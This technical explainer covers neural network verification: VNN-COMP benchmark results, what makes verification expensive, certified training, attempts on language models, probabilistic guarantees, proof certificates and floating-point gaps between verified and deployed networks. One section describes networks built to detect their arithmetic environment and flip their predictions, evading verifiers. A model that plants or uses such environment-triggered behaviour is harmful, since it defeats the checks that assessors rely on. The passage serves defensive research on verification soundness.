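| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 |

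The lattice networks compute several linear functions and combine them with minimum and maximum operations. James Ferlez, who proposed them, rewrote them as ordinary fully connected networks so that more tools could read them. As a result, many of the weights are zero, and the parameter count greatly overstates the amount of computation. The networks also have only two inputs, so the input space is easy to cut into small boxes. Even SobolBox got all 32 right, because its samples can cover a square densely.

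The drone benchmark has the fewest parameters but was hard for most tools. The tools must check that a function decreases as the controller steers the drone back to rest, which would guarantee stable flight. The input set is a ring-shaped region of possible flight states, far larger than the small neighbourhood of one image. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled every case. PyRAT found eight of the 12 counterexamples and proved none of the 68 true properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) quotes the α,β-CROWN team as saying that a new way of discarding parts of the input set had cut the running time on such problems by more than half.

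VGG16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition. Its instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances, taking 9 to 26 seconds on each of 15 and 1,051 to 1,103 seconds on each of the other three. The time limits averaged 20 minutes, so those three probably finished with little to spare. The most likely reason for the jump in time is that few pixels could change in the 15 faster instances. NeuralSAT and PyRAT settled 15 instances each, and Vibecheck settled 16. The benchmark description states how many pixels may change but not by how much, so an assessor cannot tell from a result of 18 out of 18 what kind of disturbance VGG16 withstands.

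The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16. They were designed to be easier to verify than standard models, with only two or three layers and a simpler form of normalisation, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With ε = 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT reported proofs for all 200, a result that the next section examines.

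The proposers had removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample and every image that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust, so 123 out of 200 does not estimate the share of images that a verifier can handle. The CIFAR-100 proposers also removed the easy proofs. Shares from these benchmarks are useful for comparing tools, but to know what to expect on a new network, an assessor has to try a sample of that network's properties.

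### What makes a network expensive to verify

Branch and bound has to split unstable neurons, and their number depends on the input set as well as on the network. Consider a first-layer neuron whose sum is z0 at the centre of an ε-ball. When each input may move by up to ε, the sum may move by up to

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + …)

in either direction, where w_1, w_2 and so on are the neuron's weights. The neuron is unstable if z0 is closer to zero than that. With 784 inputs, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the sum may move by 3.92. If only one input may change, it moves by about 0.005, and almost every neuron is stable. A network with 138 million parameters can therefore be easy to verify for one changing pixel, while a far smaller one is hard when all its inputs may change.

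The formula also shows why verification takes more computation for a larger ε. Increasing ε makes more neurons unstable and widens the range of each one, which loosens the straight lines that bound it. These looser bounds then widen the ranges in later layers further.

The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and simply returns z. But the network could compute the same value as

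ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

with two neurons that are both unstable. If a verifier bounds each of them by straight lines, it can no longer tell that this expression equals z, and the best upper limit it gets on the difference between the two is 0.5 instead of zero. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes networks harder to verify by destabilising stable neurons in this general way without changing the function. Its 2026 benchmark mixes altered and original networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, while NNV settled 57 and n2v 33. Ladner and colleagues do not report the altered networks separately, so the scores alone do not show how much difficulty the change added.

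#### Functions that never become exact

The type of nonlinear function matters at least as much as the number of neurons. A ReLU neuron becomes exactly linear after one split, but a transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and no number of splits makes such a product linear. If both factors lie between −r and r, the best linear upper bounds on their product are off by as much as r². Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter but does not remove it, so a verifier can keep splitting forever without reaching a case it represents exactly. Enough splits may still prove a property that holds with some margin, but unlike for ReLU networks, the search is not guaranteed to end. Kaulen and colleagues accordingly describe PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks only.

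Some networks use a sign function, which returns −1 for negative sums and 1 for positive ones. This saves memory and computation but makes the bounds much looser. If a neuron's sum lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the upper line for a ReLU is off by at most 0.005, while the output of a sign function may be either −1 or 1, however narrow the range around zero.

The networks in the competition's traffic sign benchmark contain sign functions. No tool proved any of the 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and left nine undecided. The proposers tested each image with five values of ε, from 1 to 15 brightness steps. Eight of the nine undecided instances come first in their group of five, so they probably have the smallest ε, which makes counterexamples hardest to find.

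#### Memory

A verifier may also run out of memory before it runs out of time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that standard implementations of CROWN have to keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. If a verifier expresses the limits on 100,000 neurons in terms of 100,000 earlier ones, it must store 10 billion coefficients. At four bytes each, they take up 40 GB, but the largest graphics processor in the competition had 24 GB. Image networks need less memory, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the picture.

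Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the matrices over several processors, using techniques developed for training large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory, but it doesn't tighten the bounds or reduce the number of unstable neurons, so it helps most where a single CROWN pass is enough to prove the property.

### Training a network so that a verifier can handle it

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low score. Certified training reduces a loss computed for the whole ε-ball around each training image. For every wrong class, the training program uses interval propagation to compute a lower bound on the right class's lead across the ball, and it penalises the network if this bound is small or negative. The network learns weights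 for which even these crude bounds are tight.

Penalising the interval limits alone is too severe. In the running example, intervals put y between 0 and 4, although it never exceeds 2. To get the interval limit down to 2, training could halve the two output weights, but then y would never exceed 1. The network would have lost half of its range to satisfy a limit that it already met. Newer methods therefore mix two losses:

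(1 − w) · (loss on the worst image that an attack finds) + w · (loss from the interval limits)

where w lies between 0 and 1. A small w keeps more accuracy but leaves more work for the verifier. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method of this type, MTL-IBP, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

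| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
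| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Training a network to be verifiable lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get well over 90% right, while those trained for ε = 2/255 get about 84% and those trained for ε = 8/255 only 57%. Even the larger ε covers only changes of up to 8 brightness steps, which are hard to see.

Slow verification also makes it harder to compare networks. At ε = 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the normal network's. But the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, and an unknown number of those images are robust. The true share of robust images is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the normal one. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but 1,000 seconds of verification per image was not enough to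 tell.

Over the six networks, only 5% of the 60,000 attempts timed out (2,994), but at 1,000 seconds each they used almost 35 days of machine time. For the competition, Kaulen deliberately chose difficult cases, taking ten images per network, of which three had timed out and three had needed between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of these 60 instances with an average time limit of six minutes. Even if it settled all 24 of the easier ones, it also settled at least 14 of the 36 hardest. On the test sets as a whole it settled 95%, which is the better guide to what certified training makes possible.

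### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The most direct way to verify one, checking every possible text, is infeasible. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. It can avoid this only if the input set has a structure that it can reason about as a whole.

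#### Small changes to the embeddings

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same for every point in a small ball around the embeddings of a given text's tokens. It uses the version with 124 million parameters, roughly the size of VGG16. The method approximates the network around the text by its Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output responds to each input, and encloses the outputs in a zonotope. Computing the Jacobian for all 50,257 outputs would take too long, so the method builds the zonotope for a selection of them. With ε = 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 texts.

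These certificates are weaker than proofs from a sound verifier. A Jacobian describes a network only approximately, so the method widens the limits by a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the texts, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests found no wrong certificates in 450 attempts on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny. Those attempts used only 150 different texts, each tested at three values of ε. By the rule from the section on fuzzing, finding no errors in 150 independent cases shows only that the error rate is probably below about 2%.

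The input set is also very small. The embeddings of different words are much further apart than 0.002, so the ball almost certainly contains no other text. The certificate covers tiny numerical changes to the embeddings but does not cover rewordings of the question.

#### Synonyms, one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use input sets that correspond more closely to language. For each word, they include the embeddings of its synonyms and every point in between. Like the safeNLP boxes, such a set contains points that don't correspond to any word, but it also contains every sentence that swaps words for listed synonyms.

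The property verified over these sets concerns the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate one layer of a language model because their activations are easier to interpret. It does not cover GPT-2's answers. The verifier has to prove that, for any input in the set, no output number of the replacement differs from the original layer's by more than δ. To do so, it joins the two into one network that computes their difference.

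The researchers proved such a limit for every layer of GPT-2. For one type of replacement at layer 1, the limit was below 1, which is about how much the model's own values change when synonyms are substituted for words. The limit grew in the later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds alone cannot explain the growth. Retraining the replacement for layer 6 on the verifier's limits reduced the proven limit by about 90%.

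Each of these proofs covers a single layer. The verifiers cannot yet carry a set of synonyms through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build each layer's input set from the values it receives when they run altered sentences. Sentences they did not run may produce values outside this set, which the proofs do not cover. The results for the separate layers therefore cannot be combined into a proof about the complete model.

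Even a much stronger verifier often couldn't prove that a language model's prediction stays the same for every synonym, because that property is often false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases, so the property fails for at least a fifth of the sentences. It isn't clear that this is a fault, since two phrasings can reasonably continue in different ways. The right answer for an image of a 7 is clear, but verifying a language model first requires a property that is precise enough to check and that a good model would satisfy.

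#### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Agarwal and colleagues instead approximate a transformer with a single attention layer by a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that assigns a probability to each text. Existing algorithms can check properties of automata, and any property proved for the automaton would carry over to the model if the two are close enough.

The first step is to show that a recurrent network can compute the same attention result one token at a time. This network needs the last token's query before it reads the first token, so it needs a fresh pass for each position in the text. The next step is to build the automaton from a table with a row for every possible prefix and a column for every possible suffix, up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, prefixes of up to two tokens already give more than 2.5 billion rows. The method is practical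 for small alphabets, or after reducing the vocabulary to a few categories.

Finally, a statistical test compares texts from the model with the automaton. It doesn't need access to the weights, so an outsider could apply it to a commercial model. If the model passes, the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, summed over all texts, are at most ε, with a stated level of confidence. The probability of any particular kind of text can then differ by at most ε/2. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the automaton never produces a banned word, the model may still produce one in up to one text in 200.

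### Guarantees with a probability attached

When proof is infeasible, an assessor can settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability. The two main methods, randomised smoothing and conformal prediction, require only running the network, so they work for networks of any size and with any type of nonlinearity, but they give quite different guarantees.

#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier by a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each input number. If the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2 under this noise, the vote cannot change for any input within a distance

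R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the summed squares of the changes.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane. If the plane lies R away from the input, a share p = Φ(R/σ) of the noisy copies falls on the correct side. Moving the input by R towards the plane puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. For any other boundary with the same p, the input must move at least R before the vote is tied.

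With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Changing each of an image's d inputs by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε·√d, so a radius of 0.58 covers changes of up to 2.7 brightness steps in every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, but less than half a step for a VGG16 image with 150,528 inputs. The method works on networks of any size, but its radius covers less of the usual ε-ball as the number of inputs grows.

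The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so the developer has to deploy the vote and run the network many times for each answer. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise. The tester can only estimate p by sampling, which leaves a small chance, chosen in advance, that the stated radius is too large. Apart from this chance, the guarantee covers every input within the radius, including those an attacker chooses.

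#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction estimates a limit on how extreme a network's output will be for typical inputs. The tester draws inputs at random from X, runs the network and records how extreme each output is. After 999 such runs, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% probability of giving an output no more extreme than the worst one recorded. This holds for any network and any distribution, because each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to give the most extreme output. The 99.9% is also an average over possible draws of the first 999 inputs, so an unlucky draw can give a limit that covers less than 99.9% of new inputs.

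In the running example, the largest of 999 random outputs is typically about 1.996. The tester can then state that y stays below this limit for 99.9% of random inputs. The true maximum is 2, so someone who read the limit as a proof would wrongly accept the property y ≤ 1.999, which fails on only about one random input in 4,000.

Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, offer this method alongside their ordinary proofs. The NNV team says that it scales better to larger networks and input sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor who receives an "unsat" from either tool therefore needs to know which mode produced it. A conformal result may be good enough for a camera with random sensor noise if the tester's samples resemble that noise. It offers no protection against an attacker, who will search for the one input in 4,000 that fails and can use it repeatedly.

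## Checking the proof and the deployed program

A verifier that reports a property as "proved" may itself contain bugs. Even a correct proof is about a mathematical function, while the device runs compiled code on rounded numbers. An assessor therefore needs evidence that the verifier is correct and that the proved property still holds for the running code.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

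Ladner and colleagues count each tool's answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had none in the main track. The other eight tools had 1,135 in total.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
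| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in distribution shift, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A false "proved" and a true "violated" with a garbled counterexample each count as one fault, although the first hides a failure of the network and the second only wastes the user's time. Most of Agate's faults are probably garbled counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, describes the tool as work in progress and reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. The safeNLP results fit this explanation, since 662 instances have a counterexample and Agate got 661 faults and no credit for any violation.

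For the other tools, the totals don't show how many faults were false proofs. The distribution-shift benchmark has 64 provable instances and eight with counterexamples. ACT got credit for all 64 proofs and one violation, and a fault on each of the other seven instances. These results look worrying because a tool that output "proved" almost every time would produce them, but a tool that found the violations and reported them badly would too. The organisers publish every tool's result files, so an assessor who plans to rely on a tool can look up each of its faults.

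### Networks with known answers

The competition can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks reduce this problem with purpose-built networks.

SoundnessBench has 60 instances on two small networks, which use only common layers that most tools can read. Some instances contain counterexamples planted where the usual gradient attacks have trouble finding them.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Wrong or unsupported | No verdict |
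|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

CORA found none of the planted counterexamples, but it reported no proof that another tool refuted, which is acceptable for a sound verifier. NeuralSAT's eight faults are more serious if they were false proofs. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, got one fault on it.

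The proposer of SAT ReLU, the logic-puzzle benchmark from the previous section, knew in advance which formulas had a solution. On this benchmark, SuperSimple, which computes bounds once and never splits, got credit for 31 proofs and had 14 faults. If the networks follow the encoding described in that section, no sound method of this kind can prove any of the 50 unsolvable formulas, so the 31 credited answers were right by accident.

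When every input is 0.5, y1 equals 1 for every formula, as the previous section showed, and only the second output, y2, rules the point out. A solution needs y2 to be zero, and here it is well above zero, but straight-line bounds don't show this. Each input x contributes x − ReLU(2x − 1) to y2. Since 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, the upper line for this ReLU is x, so the lower bound on the contribution is x − x = 0. A verifier that relies on these lines cannot rule the point out without splitting.

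The 31 proofs therefore need another explanation, most likely rounding. The maximum value of y1 is exactly 1. If a rounded calculation puts the limit at 0.9999999, the tool seems to have shown that no solution exists, whether or not the formula is solvable. The 31 correct answers would then be no better justified than the 14 faults.

### Two hundred proofs for the vision transformers

On the vision transformers, ACT reported 200 proofs, and the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. No tool found a counterexample to any instance, so ACT got full marks.

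The absence of counterexamples is weak evidence that the verifiers are sound, because the proposers had already removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. The attack took 100 gradient steps from each of 1,000 starting points, so any counterexample that remains is hard to find. The proposers warn that this filtering may prevent the benchmark from revealing unsound verifiers.

Other results give reasons to doubt ACT's 77 extra proofs. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT proved 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT doesn't seem to compute tighter bounds in general. It also had the seven faults on distribution shift, and it did not enter SoundnessBench. The extra proofs may still be correct, and ACT might have a better method for attention layers, but its developers' description does not mention one. An assessor should count these instances as unsettled until another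 tool confirms them or ACT passes a test on transformers with planted counterexamples.

A check that takes less computation is to compare a verifier's bounds with values from ordinary runs. In the running example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) never exceeds 2. If a bug made the verifier report an upper bound of 1.5, any input with x1 + x2 above 1.5 would expose the error. Such inputs fill 3.1% of the square, so 100 random runs would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. ACT has this kind of check built in. It can catch a wrong bound but not a search that skips one of its cases, because every bound the verifier did compute may still be correct.

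### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up, with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8, and call it "vibe-coded". It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It produced 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, with no recorded fault.

A clean record is most informative on instances that have a counterexample the tool missed, because an unsound verifier may report a proof there. Vibecheck missed counterexamples on at least 22 instances. On the traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, so Vibecheck missed at least 14. By the same reasoning, it missed at least six in SoundnessBench and two among the malware classifiers. It gave no verdict on any of these instances. This is decent evidence that its bounds are sound on common layers, but 22 cases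 cannot rule out a rare bug, and they don't test layer types that the competition didn't include.

The same reservations apply to hand-written verifiers, several of which had worse records. An assessor would depend less on a tool's record if the tool supplied a proof that someone else could check.

### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To make a proof checkable too, a verifier can write out a certificate, a record of the proof steps that a much simpler program can check.

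For ReLU networks, the certificate can rest on Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then some of them, multiplied by non-negative numbers and added up, give an outright contradiction such as 0 ≥ 0.5. The certificate lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem and the multipliers for each case. For Property P (y ≤ 2.5) in the running example, it would contain three cases:

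| Case | Inequalities and multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | 1 × (h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1), 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

Each sum contradicts y > 2.5. The checker confirms that the cases cover every on/off combination, that no multiplier is negative and that the sums are correct. It must also confirm the upper line for h2. That line depends on x1 − x2 lying between −2 and 2, so the certificate must justify those limits in the same way.

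The checker doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If gradient steps on a graphics processor, an unlucky splitting rule or a bug produces bad ones, the sums don't prove the property and the checker rejects the certificate. Small rounding errors do no harm if the property holds with a margin. If the multiplier for x1 ≤ 1 in the first case is 0.5000001 instead of 0.5, the x1 terms no longer cancel exactly, and the limit on y rises from 2 to 2.0000002. That still proves y ≤ 2.5, but the checker would reject y ≤ 2, even though it is true, because it holds with no margin.

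Isac, Barrett and colleagues built this kind of proof production into Marabou in 2022. They reported that it succeeded in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu networks and added little to the running time. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who developed NeuralSAT, later proposed a certificate format that different verifiers can share, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. A certificate in this format records the activation patterns at which the search stopped, and the checker recomputes the bounds for each one.

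The overhead depends on the size of the search. In the earlier test by Wang and colleagues, the branch-and-bound verifier averaged about 510,000 cases per property on a small image classifier. With 1,000 four-byte multipliers per case, the certificate for one property would take about 2 GB. Recording only the patterns saves most of that space, but the checker then has to repeat much of the verifier's work. ACAS Xu is a favourable example because its networks need few cases.

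The checker may have bugs too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues addressed this by writing a certified checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system in which programmers can prove theorems about their own code. The certified checker also lets people use a network verifier inside an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, without having to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal for the competition is to require a proof for every "unsat", but the 2026 rules did not.

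A certificate does not show that the property is the right one or that the network file matches the deployed network. It also usually applies to the network as a function on real numbers.

### What rounding does to a network

A computer stores most numbers in a network in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format, single precision, keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2^24 = 16,777,216 it skips every odd number, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24 and

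2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0

in single precision. In the 64-bit format, double precision, the result is 1. The order matters as well, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

We can make the running example fail in this way. If both inputs lie between −0.9 and 0.9, y never exceeds 1.8. Changing the last layer to add 2^24 to y and then subtract it leaves the network unchanged as a function on real numbers, and a verifier can prove that y ≤ 1.9. At the input (0.9, 0), however, the program adds 1.8 to 16,777,216, rounds the sum to the nearest even number, 16,777,218, and returns 2.

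Rounding affects both the verifier and the deployed network. It can make the verifier's bounds slightly wrong, so careful tools round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool when it runs on an ordinary processor. A verifier whose own arithmetic is exact may still not account for rounding in the deployed network. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap.

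Part of the gap exists before any rounding, because the ONNX file format does not formally define what its operations compute. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the documentation describes convolution, the main operation in image networks, in a single sentence and leaves the details to other software. Two programs may therefore handle the same file differently.

### Why a sound verifier may not bound the deployed network

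*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness, in which the verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, in which they contain every output the deployed program may produce. The deployed output depends on the number format, the hardware, the library and the order of the additions. That order can vary between runs on parallel hardware, so a single input may have several possible outputs.

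The researchers show that the problem arises even when a program only adds constants. In the earlier example of 2^24, 1 and −2^24, suppose a verifier uses single-precision interval arithmetic and rounds outwards. If it adds the numbers in that order, the first sum lies between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the final interval runs from 0 to 2. If it starts with 2^24 − 2^24, every step is exact and the final interval contains only 1. Both intervals contain the true answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound in either order. But a deployed program that adds the numbers in the first order returns 0, which lies outside the second interval.

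Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the verifier adds numbers in the order that gives the program's lowest or highest result. That order is hard to find, because ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways and a neuron that takes a small image of a handwritten digit as input adds up 784 products. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it only brings the limits closer to the exact output, which the deployed program does not compute.

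To show that the difference matters, the researchers made networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour in response. Such a network classifies normally in one environment but can flip its predictions for most inputs in another. All the verifiers they tested gave wrong answers about these networks. Laboratory tests could also miss the change if the deployed device computes differently, because the environment triggers it, whatever the input. An assessor who receives a network from an untrusted supplier should therefore test it on the same hardware and software as the final product.

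To build these networks, an attacker must control the weights and know the deployment environment. They don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network.

### How often rounding matters in practice

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured this for a type of certifier that makes one short calculation per input. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the lead of the winning class can change per unit of change in the input, and certifies the input if

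lead > L · ε

Distance here is Euclidean, as in randomised smoothing. Suppose the running example assigns an input to class A if y is above 1. At (0.9, 0), y exceeds this threshold by 0.8. Since y changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the certificate covers every input change smaller than 0.4.

Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computed in exact fractions, without rounding, on networks that ran in single precision. The networks classified handwritten digits, items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. A search over all representable inputs found false certificates for each network, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. When the networks ran in a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at distances of 0.0004 to 0.009, which is a risk for developers who use smaller number formats to save memory.

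At the usual values of ε, Murray searched for ordinary images that refuted a certificate and found none for the three trained networks. He then altered the networks as in the running example, adding large constants in the last hidden layer and cancelling them afterwards. The certifier's calculation stayed the same and the accuracy changed little, falling from 98.40% to 98.33% for digits.

| Images | ε | Certificates refuted, trained network | Certificates refuted, altered network |
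|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | none | 24 (0.25%) |
| Clothing | 0.25 | none | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | none | 370 (7.9%) |

The search can miss counterexamples, so all of these counts are minimums. They suggest that, for an ordinary network in single precision, rounding errors are usually much smaller than the margin by which a property holds. The proof does not establish this, since the certifier gave the same certificates to the altered networks. An assessor should ask for the proved limit and check that the gap between it and the required limit is larger than the rounding errors. If the required limit is 2.5, a proved limit of 2 leaves room for errors of 0.000001, but a proved limit of 2.4999999 does not.

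### When a counterexample counts

Rounding can also cast doubt on a "violated" verdict. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the field's mailing list, Wu (2025) reported that some inputs in that year's competition violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published one set of results with no tolerance and another with a small tolerance. The tools in fifth and sixth place switched positions between the two sets.

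Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem being solved. In the running example, y ≤ 2 is true on the whole square, but if the checker lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, the point (1.0001, 0) gives y = 2.0002 and seems to refute it. One tool could then get credit for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same property.

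Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers discard the output the tool reports and run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor. If the result satisfies the query exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "unsat" answer from another tool. If it misses by no more than 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools.

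Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. Suppose a query asks for an input with y ≥ 2.00005. None exists, so "unsat" is right, but the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which is close enough for "sat" to earn full points too. For an assessor, only an exactly valid counterexample refutes a property, and only for the program that produced the output. The sensible test is therefore to run the input on the deployed system. If the violation disappears there, the test still shows that the property holds at that point by a very small margin at best.

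### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a limit D on the rounding errors in the lead, which covers every input within ε:

lead > L · ε + D

A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace D. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount even when their inputs are almost identical, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. The method also has to rule out overflow, because the usual bounds on rounding error don't hold if it occurs.

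The new check rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. It took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and lowered certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but running the network in double precision before deployment gave a tighter D and recovered most of it. GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network. In single precision it proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks, because its allowance for rounding used up the margins.

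The guarantee holds only if the hardware rounds every operation to the nearest representable number, as the common standard prescribes. The theory covers fully connected networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding of their own, which includes ReLU but excludes tanh. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. Generative AI did much of the work, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems. Trusting AI-written proofs in this way is safer than trusting AI-written code, because Rocq checks every step. However, the Python program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified.

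### Verifying the C code

Another way to close the gap is to verify the code itself with general-purpose software verifiers, which already account for rounding in C programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the correct answer to every task in advance, often because they had built the program to have that answer.

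One example concerns SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in single precision it does:

| x | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

Adding 1 causes this. The sum 16.00000286 falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up to 16.00000381, so the denominator grows too much and the result drops. A verifier that works with real numbers would prove that the function is monotone, even though the program is not.

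The software verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks on average, and incorrect ones on 3%. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong, a far higher error rate than most tools had in the neural network competition. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and they lacked full support for the standard mathematical library. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh brought only minor gains. Most tools had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, so these figures may soon be out of date. But at present nobody can expect a software verifier to prove a robustness property for a whole image classifier.

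Exhaustive testing may be enough for a small piece of code. A function of one single-precision number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. To check that the function never decreases as its input increases, the computer only has to compare the outputs for each input and the next. The result is as good as a proof for that compiled function on that machine. A function of two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible input pairs, which is too many to test.

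### Fixed-point networks

Developers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which is easier to reason about. It stores each number as a whole number of small steps, for example steps of 1/256. As long as sums fit the format, addition is exact and its order doesn't matter. Multiplication still rounds, but the error has a fixed limit. For this reason, *No Soundness in the Real World* describes fixed-point arithmetic as an interesting route to practically sound verification.

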